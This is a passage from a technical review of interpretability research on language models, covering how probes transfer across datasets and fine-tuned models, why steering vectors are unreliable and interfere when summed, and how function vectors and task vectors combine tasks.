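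Text-only baselines help test whether probes detect more than a prompt's wording. Tsatsos trained a classifier on counts of short character sequences in the same prompts, and it reached an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes. But XSTest is designed to make vocabulary a poor guide, and the margin shrank on OR-Bench, which has 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful. There, the text classifier scored 0.64 and the four probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84. The probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts as unsafe, but at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions, so they seem to respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. *Structured but Silent* (2026) found a clearer advantage for probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, these probes were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with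 about 62 per cent for three text-based classifiers.

Mishra and colleagues also compared the probes with each model's own answers. They asked the model whether a statement was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. The probes' AUC was 0.04 to 0.05 higher than that score's in the two smaller models, but at most 0.01 higher in the two larger ones.

### How transfer depends on parallelism

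The formula of Yang and colleagues for a shape probe trained on red objects and applied to blue ones follows from simple geometry. Only the component of the blue shape step along the probe counts. Measured from their midpoint, the blue squares and circles therefore have average scores of +Lα/2 and −Lα/2, where L is the length of the blue step and α the parallelism. If individual scores follow a normal curve around these averages with standard deviation σ, a mistake occurs whenever the noise carries a score past zero. This gives

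error ≈ Φ(−k·α), with k = L/2σ

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and k is half the separation between the classes, in units of noise.

| Parallelism α | Error at k = 2 | Error at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | below 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.6 | 88% | 99.9% |

At zero parallelism, the probe's accuracy is at chance, and at negative values it is below chance because the probe reverses the classes. The last column shows why successful transfer is weak evidence for addition. When the classes are far apart compared with the noise, a parallelism of 0.4 is enough for 98 per cent accuracy. But at that parallelism, adding the red step to a blue circle would not bring it closer to the blue square, which requires a parallelism above 0.5 when the steps are equally long.

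The formula also assumes that someone has re-centred the probe for the new context, which requires knowing the averages of both classes there. Suppose k is 2 and the steps are perfectly parallel, but all the blue scores are two units of noise higher than the red ones. With the old threshold, the probe would classify about half the blue circles as squares, and the overall error would be 25 per cent instead of 2. In Tsatsos's experiment, a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Such shifts don't affect the AUC, because it only compares scores within one dataset.

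### How probes hold up in practice

Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe still works after the model is trained further. Each of the four base models had two successors, one fine-tuned to follow instructions and the other fine-tuned on reasoning text written by a stronger model (distillation). Further training rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 17 to 35 degrees, but the original probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

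If the classes are equal, round clouds and nothing else changes, a rotation by θ should leave a share cos θ of the separation between them, by the same reasoning as in Yang and colleagues' formula. For the distilled models, this predicts that 82 to 86 per cent of the separation remains, but the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights and so didn't affect its score. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". These rotated by similar amounts after distillation, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness. Probes do sometimes transfer badly from a base model to a fine-tuned one, and Leask and Al Moubayed found that simple transformations of the representation space are partly responsible in some cases.

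A change of dataset can do more damage than a change of model. Mishra and colleagues took 500 questions from one collection of medical exams, MedQA, and used Claude to rewrite the correct and incorrect answers in four styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. They trained probes on the textbook versions in four models and changed one thing at a time:

| Change from training to test | Average drop in AUC |
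|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Other writing styles | 0.10 |
| Another exam collection (MMLU) | 0.12 |
| Another exam collection (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.60, which is close to guessing. Rewriting 100 of its questions in MedQA's format made no difference. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the exam writers constructed the wrong answers. If they are right, the probe's direction partly separates correct answers from the kind of wrong answer in MedQA, and calling it a "truth direction" claims too much. The figure for writing styles is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers chose the best layer for each style on the test data. Other ways of choosing the layer gave drops of 0.08 to 0.16. Training on all four styles together recovered 0.06 on average in the three styles that the textbook probe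 had not seen, but slightly reduced performance on textbook prose.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes for language learners' proficiency. The probes' performance fell by 37.9 per cent on unfamiliar collections of texts, apparently because they had relied on the language and topic of each text. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes also perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

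Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how much more text a model would write, and compared them with always guessing the median length for the test dataset. Probes trained on natural language beat this guess in 29 of 44 tests on other datasets, while probes trained on synthetic tasks, such as counting, did so in 2 of 28. The difference may arise because the datasets have different noise and average scores, or because a probe trained on a narrow task fits quirks of that task and points away from the concept vector. Parallelism cannot explain it, because the cosine between two concept vectors is the same in both directions.

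### Adding "above" to "left"

Tehenan and colleagues also tested addition directly. They averaged the activations for each relation, added the vectors for pairs such as "above" and "left", and compared the sum with the vector for the diagonal relation, "above and left". After principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions in which the data vary most, the mean cosine over four diagonals was 0.993. In the full activation space, it was 0.395, an angle of 67 degrees. At that cosine, even a sum scaled to the best possible length accounts for only 16 per cent of the squared length of the diagonal's vector.

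The results agree if "above and left" lies between "above" and "left" in the few dimensions that best distinguish the relations, while most of its vector lies in other dimensions. The sum is an excellent prediction if later layers read position only from the reduced space, but it leaves most of the vector unexplained if they use other dimensions too. When the researchers added front and back, the twelve diagonals had cosines of 0.82 to 1.00 in the reduced space and 0.25 to 0.41 in the full space.

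High cosines are also easier to get in few dimensions. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine above 0.99 about 4 or 5 per cent of the time, but in thousands of dimensions this almost never happens. Four close matches in the reduced space are still unlikely to be luck. Comparing each diagonal with the wrong sums, such as "below" plus "right" for "above and left", would have been a useful control. Some of the similarity in the full space may come from features that all statements about position share.

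### Near-orthogonal vectors

A cosine near zero between two concept vectors is weak evidence that the model represents the concepts separately, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal too. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. In 4,096 dimensions, 95 per cent of random pairs are within two degrees of a right angle. A cosine of 0.02 between the vectors for truth and politeness would therefore be within the range expected by chance. By the same standard, the cosine of 0.395 for the spatial sums is far above chance.

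Changing the coordinates can also make directions orthogonal. Lee and colleagues point to evidence that whitening, which rescales a space so that the data vary equally in every direction, can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even when the concepts are not causally separable. Without rescaling, a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the cosine. Tsatsos found that the unscaled cosine between the safety directions of one base model and its successor ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were held out. Interpreting a cosine therefore requires a baseline from the same space, such as the cosine between directions built in the same way from unrelated labels.

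Orthogonality would not establish additivity even if it were well above chance. In the shape-and-colour example, the shape and colour vectors are orthogonal no matter how large the interaction term is.

### Reading human preferences

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested whether a language model's activations reveal which of two replies a person preferred. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, is a looped transformer, which means that it passes each token through the same layers several times, in this case four. The replies and the human choices came from a public dataset released by Anthropic. The first version of the paper reported striking results, which Kirin later corrected:

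| Readout | First version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Small nonlinear evaluator, comparing two replies | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference between two replies | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe labelling one reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.9% |

The evaluator had a position bias: in about three quarters of pairs, it chose whichever reply came first. Kirin had trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. It scored 94.9 per cent in a rerun of that test, but 19.2 per cent when the replies were swapped. In the first version's check for order effects, swapping the replies moved the scores in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. But adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so the check could not reveal the bias, which was a constant in favour of the first reply. The third version scores each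 pair in both orders and subtracts one score from the other, which cancels the constant.

The linear probes' training data overlapped with their test pairs. For the probe on differences, Kirin turned each pair into two rows, the preferred reply's activation minus the other's and the same vector with its sign flipped, then divided the rows at random between training and test data. A linear probe without an offset that classifies one of these rows correctly must also classify the other correctly, so fitting the training rows guaranteed correct answers on many test rows. For the probe on single replies, about three quarters of the test replies had their partner in the training data, with the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe tended to give a test reply its partner's label, which pushed its accuracy far below chance. Splitting the data by pair removed both errors.

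The second version corrected these leaks but reported only 56.5 per cent accuracy for the probe on differences. Its software had cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. In 8 per cent of the test pairs the two inputs were identical, nearly always because of this cut, and each of these pairs counted as a mistake.

The remaining signal is weak but real. A simple rule based on the length of the replies and the size of their activations reached 52.9 per cent on the same pairs, 8.6 points below the linear probe.

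Kirin also withdrew the evidence for the claim that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. The first version had drawn this conclusion because the probe on differences did much better than the probe on single replies. But if h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two replies, then w·(h₁ − h₂) = w·h₁ − w·h₂. A linear probe on differences therefore scores each reply separately and subtracts, as one would when ranking replies with the other probe. It cannot represent a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, because no set of scores produces that ranking. Its success cannot show that preferences have the form of a numerical utility, since the method assumes that they do. Kirin then compared two small nonlinear networks, one that scored each reply separately and one that read both together. They reached 64.9 and 65.6 per cent, and the uncertainty in the difference,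 from 0.0 to 1.4 points, is too large to settle the question.

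## Steering with one vector and with several

Steering tests whether a direction affects what a model does, which probing does not. Goals can be added as vectors only if each vector reliably changes behaviour on its own and keeps its effect when summed with others.

### Making a vector and adding it

The most common recipe, contrastive activation addition, turns pairs of contrasting examples into a concept vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model with 32 layers, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour. One set concerns impatience and includes a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The model reads each question twice, once ending in the impatient answer, "B", and once in the patient answer, "A". Braun recorded the residual stream after layer 13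 at the answer letter, subtracted the patient activation from the impatient one, and averaged the differences over 250 questions:

s = (1/n) · Σ [a(question i, impatient) − a(question i, patient)]

To steer the model, one adds a multiple of s to the output of the same layer at every step of the answer:

a → a + λs

The number λ is the steering strength. Suppose three questions give the differences (3, 1), (2, −2) and (1, 1). Their mean is (2, 0), so steering at strength 1 moves an activation from (−1, 4) to (1, 4), and strength 2 moves it to (3, 4). The second entries cancel in the average, and differences due to the answer letter should cancel too if the impatient answer is A in some questions and B in others.

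A vector can separate examples well when built from far fewer examples than it needs for a stable direction. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty about one's limits and overclaiming, from matched stories written by language models. With eight stories on each side, the vectors separated new stories with a median AUC between 0.81 and 0.93, but two vectors from separate batches had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories on each side, the cosine rose to 0.99.

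### When steering goes the wrong way

Braun measured success by the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. On average, steering shifted this gap in the intended direction, but it shifted the gap the other way for about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. The test questions had the same format as the training questions, so a change of context cannot explain these failures.

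Steering worked better for behaviours whose individual difference vectors pointed in similar directions. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, so their mean is short. A typical difference was about twice as long as the mean in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, these ratios would imply an average parallelism of about 0.25 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.07 for the least. Even the higher figure is slightly below that for inflection in word2vec. The mean can still steer because the test depends only on the gap between two answers, and much of the variation between the differences may not affect that gap.

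The other predictor was how well the two kinds of activation separate along the steering vector. The two kinds overlapped heavily in the least steerable datasets. Logistic regression found directions with almost no overlap even in those datasets, but this is uninformative because Braun fitted it to the same 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. However, when Braun compared seven ways to write the training prompts, adding instructions or worked examples made the activation differences between paired prompts more parallel, but the resulting vectors steered no better. An instruction that recurs in every pair probably contributes the same difference each time, whether or not that difference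 matters for the answer. How parallel the differences are therefore helps to predict which behaviours one can steer, but making them more parallel doesn't make a behaviour easier to steer.

For steering to work, a concept's direction also has to line up with the map from activations to output words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined 24 families of concepts. Some were present in the activations but did not line up with this map, and adding their vectors had no effect.

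Some vectors reverse the intended behaviour on average across inputs. In three models and with five concepts, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found attention heads whose vectors detect a concept well but suppress it when added. Adding such a vector made later heads respond as if the concept were absent, so the researchers could identify such vectors without generating any text. Flipping the sign of the vectors they identified improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9 and 138 per cent. They regard the later heads' response as a symptom of the reversal and do not claim that it is the cause.

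### One vector on different inputs

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a geometric explanation of why the same vector works on one input and fails on another. For each input, they subtract the activation for the plain prompt from the activation for the same prompt with an instruction to express the concept, and call the difference that input's axis. A shared steering vector has a part along the axis, which moves the output towards the concept, and a part perpendicular to it, which helps or hinders depending on its direction. The helpful perpendicular directions differ between inputs. If you draw the perpendicular directions as a disc around the axis, the helpful ones form wedges, and a stack of these discs makes a cylinder.

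According to this account, the axis does not determine the helpful wedge, because a model has more concepts than dimensions. Suppose three concepts have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An axis of (1, 1) could come from the third concept alone or from the first two together, and steering in the same direction perpendicular to that axis could help in one case and hinder in the other.

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. When they shrank the perpendicular part, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. Inputs with similar axes did not need similar strengths (correlation −0.034).

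The first result is good evidence that the perpendicular part matters. The near-zero correlation fits the theory, but it could also come from noise in judging when a concept first appears. Gao and colleagues also mapped the disc for individual inputs and found stable regions where steering worked well or badly. These regions are weak support for the theory, since any smooth function that slopes across a disc is higher on one side. The theory also treats each concept's direction as fixed, but an interaction between the vector and the input in later layers could produce the same variation. In slides on the work, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) concludes that steering is reliable only on average.

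### Comparison with prompting

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with simpler ways of controlling a model, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so one low rating makes it low. For each steering method and concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

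Some of the vectors came from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and usually label them automatically from the texts that activate them.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
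| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered much better than any of the vectors. How well a vector detected a concept was a poor predictor of how well it steered. The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the probe's steering score was less than half as high. Choosing sparse-autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Stronger steering always made the replies less relevant to the instruction.

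Difference-of-means vectors can score much higher than the 0.239 they got in AxBench. Scherbakov and colleagues report mean scores of 1.18 to 1.27 on a similar scale, at the best layer and strength for each of three models. Their concepts were broad, their stories came in matched pairs, and each test prompt was about the concept's theme. In AxBench, many concepts concerned individual words or symbols, the examples with and without the concept answered different instructions, and the test instructions were unrelated to the concept. The low AxBench score therefore partly reflects a harder task and less carefully constructed vectors. Prompting would probably improve on the easier task too, so steering might still not beat it.

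### Why sums interfere

To steer towards several traits, the obvious method is to add their vectors:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

When trait vectors of unequal length are added, one trait can dominate. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the vectors for five personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B and found that the longest was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors with lengths 2.8 and 1 are orthogonal, their sum has a cosine of 0.94 with the longer and 0.34 with the shorter. The dominant trait also changed from layer to layer, so a balance that works at one layer may fail at another.

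Scaling every vector to length 1 makes their lengths equal but doesn't change the angles between them. If two such vectors have a cosine of c, their sum has a component of 1 + c along each. Ghasemi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert", so each trait gets only 0.55 of its intended push. The cosine between "casual" and "empathetic" was 0.46, so each gets 1.46. A push of exactly 1 along both directions takes a vector of length 1.91 for the first pair and 1.17 for the second. Conflicting traits therefore need a longer steering vector, which is more likely to damage the text.

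Orthogonalisation removes the second vector's component along the first. For the conflicting pair, this restores the push along "concise" from 0.55 to 1 but lowers the push along "expert" to 0.35, leaving the two less balanced than before. For the overlapping pair, the pushes become 1 and 1.25. The outcome depends on which trait comes first.

Another option is to inject each vector at a different layer. Teun van der Weij, Massimo Poesio and Nandi Schoots reported in 2024 that merging vectors for several behaviours into one was "largely unsuccessful", but that injecting them separately at different places in the model was promising. Using different layers lets researchers choose the best one for each behaviour, but it doesn't fully separate the vectors, because the residual stream carries the earlier vector forward to the layer where the later one is added.

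### Rotation instead of addition

Ghasemi and colleagues' own method, ORBIT, rotates part of the activation. It builds a subspace from the directions for all the chosen traits and turns the activation's component in that subspace towards a target, without changing its length. It leaves the rest of the activation alone and skips tokens that already point towards every trait. It can then add a small extra push. The researchers compared this with plain sums in three models, using five conversational tones and five personality traits such as deception and humour. A language model rated the replies from 0 to 10. The table gives the average rise above the unsteered model across the three models:

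| Number combined | Tones, sum | Tones, ORBIT | Personality, sum | Personality, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 | 2.51 | 1.22 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 1.73 |

ORBIT did much better on personality traits, but its advantage almost disappeared for three tones, where plain sums scored slightly higher in two of the three models. Comparisons between rows are less certain because the ratings seem to depend on how many tones the judge considers. The unsteered Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.80 for single tones and 5.06 for pairs, although every tone appears equally often in both.

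The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of rotation. ORBIT intervenes throughout the network and only on some tokens, while researchers usually add vectors at a few layers. Rotation alone had a limited effect on tokens where the trait was weak, and the best results included the extra push, which is itself an added vector. The target of the rotation is also a weighted sum of the trait directions. The results suggest that token-by-token control works better than adding a fixed sum, but they do not show that traits combine by rotation.

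The angles between steering vectors also don't always show whether their effects on behaviour will interfere. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference, with no pairwise cosine above 0.086. Steering with them still produced overlapping changes in how independently the model acted. Interference depends on how later layers respond to each vector, as in the "cat" and "happy" example.

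### Many vectors with the same effect

A vector can reliably make a model more polite without being the direction in which the model represents politeness. Adding a small multiple λ of a vector v changes any behaviour score by approximately λ(v·g), where g is the direction in which the score rises fastest. If g is (1, 0, 0), the vectors (2, 5, 0) and (2, 0, −5) raise the score equally, although the cosine between them is only 0.14, and they may have very different off-target effects. Braun's vectors from different prompt types are probably an example, since they perform similarly on average but have cosines between 0.07 and 0.86.

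Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that infinitely many steering vectors produce the same entire output. Near a given activation, a matrix J approximates how changes in the activation affect the scores of all possible next words. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to a steering vector v has no observable effect on the output.

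The algebra is correct, but it assumes that such a v₀ exists and works for every prompt, even though J changes with the prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not measure J. They found that Llama's activations vary appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions and treated the rest as having no effect. But pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary could still have a large effect.

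Their experiments support the weaker claim. Adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors for five traits hardly changed the trait ratings, but it did change the output. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the formality vector shifted the word scores by 40.9 units, compared with 43.7 for the formality vector itself.

Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that this shift is smaller than the one from replacing the steering vector with a random vector. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one, so the ratio of the shifts would be 0.71 if all directions mattered equally. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama, so some directions may matter less in Llama.

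Their other test compared difference-of-means vectors with the direction of greatest variation in the same activations. The two had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 but led to similar trait ratings. The ratings would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

A steering vector's direction clearly matters. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B with 320 random directions, scaling them all to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts equally. The anti-sycophancy vector scored 4.23. None of the random directions scored as high, and 95 per cent scored below 2.35.

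For a control meant to be harder to beat, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which was supposed to destroy the concept. But the differences lay largely along one line, so a quarter of the resulting vectors still had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. Across these vectors, effect and cosine had a rank correlation of 0.94. Many vectors can therefore steer towards the same behaviour, but not just any vector can.

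### Matching vectors to features

If a steering vector encodes a concept, breaking it down into sparse-autoencoder features should recover the feature for that concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026), Shukla tested this on 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The vectors with the largest effect on behaviour were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts. Vectors computed without training did align with some features, mostly those for formatting and syntax.

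This is strong evidence that the two methods disagree, but the features may be at fault. In AxBench, the features detected and steered concepts less well than differences of means. Work by Mayne and colleagues, cited in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), also shows that steering vectors lie outside a sparse autoencoder's training data and contain negative amounts of some features. For example, a vector for "concise" minus "verbose" should contain a negative amount of "verbose", but the autoencoder allows only positive amounts.

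The label may also describe the wrong thing. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) notes that features selected for their effect on the output steer better than those selected for the inputs that activate them. Shukla's AxBench concepts came from automatic labels of sparse-autoencoder features, so their source dictionary contains a feature with each name. But Wu and colleagues warn that the labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Failure to recover the named feature could therefore mean either that the steering vector misses the concept or that the feature never represented it.

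## Adding tasks in activations and in weights

Steering vectors mostly change the manner of a reply. Researchers have also looked for vectors that make a model carry out a whole task, such as translating a word, and have tried to combine tasks by adding these vectors. They use two quite different kinds of vector, though many papers call both "task vectors". A function vector is a vector in activations that makes a model perform a task without the worked examples it would normally need. A weight task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. A function vector has a few thousand entries and acts at one layer during a single run, while a weight task vector has an entry for every weight and can affect every input.

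### Extracting a function vector

A language model that reads "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" will usually continue with "Yellow", although no one trained it on this task. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested whether the model compresses the examples into one vector. They ran the model on the examples followed by an irrelevant query, "Plum", and recorded the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran it on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation with the recorded one. Across 18 tasks and models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the models kept 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they reached with examples. The inserted vector also overrode conflicting examples in the prompt. When the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense and the vector came from a gerund task, the model answered with the gerund 95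 per cent of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the vector to a few attention heads:

1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of the task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with shuffled answers, which show no consistent task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
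3. Take the heads with the largest effect across all tasks (ten of them in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters) and sum their averages for the task in question.

Adding this sum to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model raised accuracy on bare queries from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J, and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in Llama 2 70B. These figures are averages over six tasks and cover only queries the model answers correctly after ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. In text such as 'The word "x", means', the vector for opposites made GPT-J produce the opposite 55 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent without it.

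Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, so the vector seems to start a computation that later layers finish. This would explain how one function vector can give the opposite of both "hot" and "cold", which no single word offset can do.

The examples of one task combine roughly by addition. According to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), each example contributes a direction to the function vector, and attention determines that direction's weight in the sum. Later layers may still combine that vector with the rest of the input non-linearly.

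### Asking for two tasks at once

Todd and colleagues tested whether function vectors for different tasks add by using the parallelogram from word analogies. One task is to copy the first item in a list, another is to copy the last, and a third is to give the capital of the first country. The vector for the capital of the last country should then be

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

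The sum uses no examples of the composite task, so that task is a held-out combination. The table compares the sum in GPT-J with ten worked examples of the task and with a function vector extracted from such examples.

| Applied to the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Sum of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
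| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Present to past | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The sum beat the extracted vector on seven tasks and beat prompting with examples on three. A model that picked one of the five listed countries at random and named its capital would be right 20 per cent of the time, so 60 per cent is well above chance. On plurals and the past tense, however, the sum recovered only about a third of the model's performance with examples.

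The results are also weaker evidence about geometry than they seem. If the four vectors formed an exact parallelogram, the sum would equal the extracted vector and score the same. The sum often scored much higher, so the two vectors must differ.

Todd and colleagues suggest that the sums work because choosing a word and transforming it are separate operations. Two transformations would be harder to combine, because their order can matter and a sum has no order. For example, the first letter of the opposite of "hot" is "c", but the first letter of "hot" has no opposite. A model also may not treat a composite task as two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied factual questions that require one fact to find another. Sometimes the intermediate answer appeared in the residual stream, and sometimes the model reached the final answer without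 any detectable trace of it. The second pattern was dominant where a constant offset in embedding space led from the question's subject to the final answer.

### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) conjectures that a function vector acts like a single example blended from the real ones. From this, the paper derives a limit on the outputs of a simplified transformer with linear attention. Given examples with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, the model multiplies a new query by a matrix proportional to the sum of the products yᵢxᵢᵀ. A function vector replaces the examples with one blended pair, x̄ and ȳ, so the sum becomes ȳx̄ᵀ and every output is a multiple of ȳ.

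Now suppose the task runs in both directions, so that "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". If x and y are the two letters' vectors, both must be multiples of ȳ, and the swap works only if y = x or y = −x. Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that function vectors would fail on two-way tasks, and tested this in Llama-7B:

| Task | Vector, forwards | Vector, backwards | Vector, both ways | Ten examples, both ways |
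|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| Present to gerund | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| Opposites | – | – | 73% | 83% |

The prediction held, but the argument behind it would also rule out tasks that work. If every output were a multiple of one vector, the model couldn't turn "go" into "going" and "walk" into "walking" either, yet with the vector it made such changes 95 per cent of the time. Llama's later layers evidently supply the mapping, and the vector selects it. A fixed vector seems unable to make that selection depend on the input. Dong and colleagues explain the success on opposites by the case y = −x, but a simpler explanation is that "give the opposite" is the same instruction for every word. Their proposed remedy, inserting a separate vector at every arrow in a prompt with examples, raised accuracy on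 two-way tasks by only one or two points in Llama-13B.

A vector that depends on the input can work better than a fixed one. *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) tested this in GPT-2-large, an older and much smaller model, in which extracted vectors scored at most 10 per cent. Training one fixed vector per task raised the score to between 45 and 65 per cent on inflections such as "go" to "going". A small network that computed a different vector for each word reached 81 to 83 per cent on the three verb inflections, at least as good as ten examples, but only 41 per cent on plurals. It scored between 0 and 3 per cent on tasks it was not trained on.

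On opposites, the fixed vector reached 42 per cent and the network reached 30 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for ten examples. Jhingran concludes that vectors can carry rules but not arbitrary word pairs, because they cannot store a table of pairs that the model lacks. But GPT-2 must already contain much of that table, since ten examples were enough to reach 70 per cent. A function vector also reached 73 per cent on opposites in Llama-7B, so the limit may come from GPT-2 or the training method.

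### A proof for one kind of data

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, prove that training can lead a transformer to answer by adding a task vector to the query. Their transformer has one attention layer. It scales the attention output to length 1, adds the query's own vector through the residual connection, and picks the nearest word. The proof relies on strong assumptions about the data:

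- Every task has a vector a, such as "capital", and a second vector b whose sign distinguishes the task's two possible items.
- All of these vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another.
- A query word is 0.1a + b or 0.1a − b, and its answer is a + b or a − b. Words may also contain parts that belong to other tasks, and a little noise.

Suppose a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Then "Japan" could be (0.1, 1) and "Tokyo" (1, 1), while "China" is (0.1, −1) and "Beijing" (1, −1). Adding a to "Japan" gives (1.1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with "Tokyo" and 0.74 with "Japan". The model therefore only has to retrieve a from the prompt.

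Whether it learns to do so depends on the training text. Bu and colleagues prove that a model trained on questions and answers, such as "What is the capital of Japan? Tokyo", retrieves a with almost nothing else mixed in. Its error on new prompts, including bare lists of word pairs, can then become arbitrarily small. A model trained on lists of pairs instead retrieves a mixture of a and b, because items in the examples happen to coincide with items in the answers and the model memorises these coincidences. In a simulation with two tasks, the list-trained model's error stayed at about 20 per cent, while the question-trained model's fell to zero.

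The theorem assumes the additive structure, since the answer minus the query is 0.9a for every item in a task, so the parallelism is 1. It therefore explains how a transformer could learn to use a shared offset, but not why real embeddings would have one. In word2vec, the offsets for factual relations were far from parallel. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to some factual tasks with one-word answers, and note that in real models the vector for the word "capital" is not quite the vector that triggers the task.

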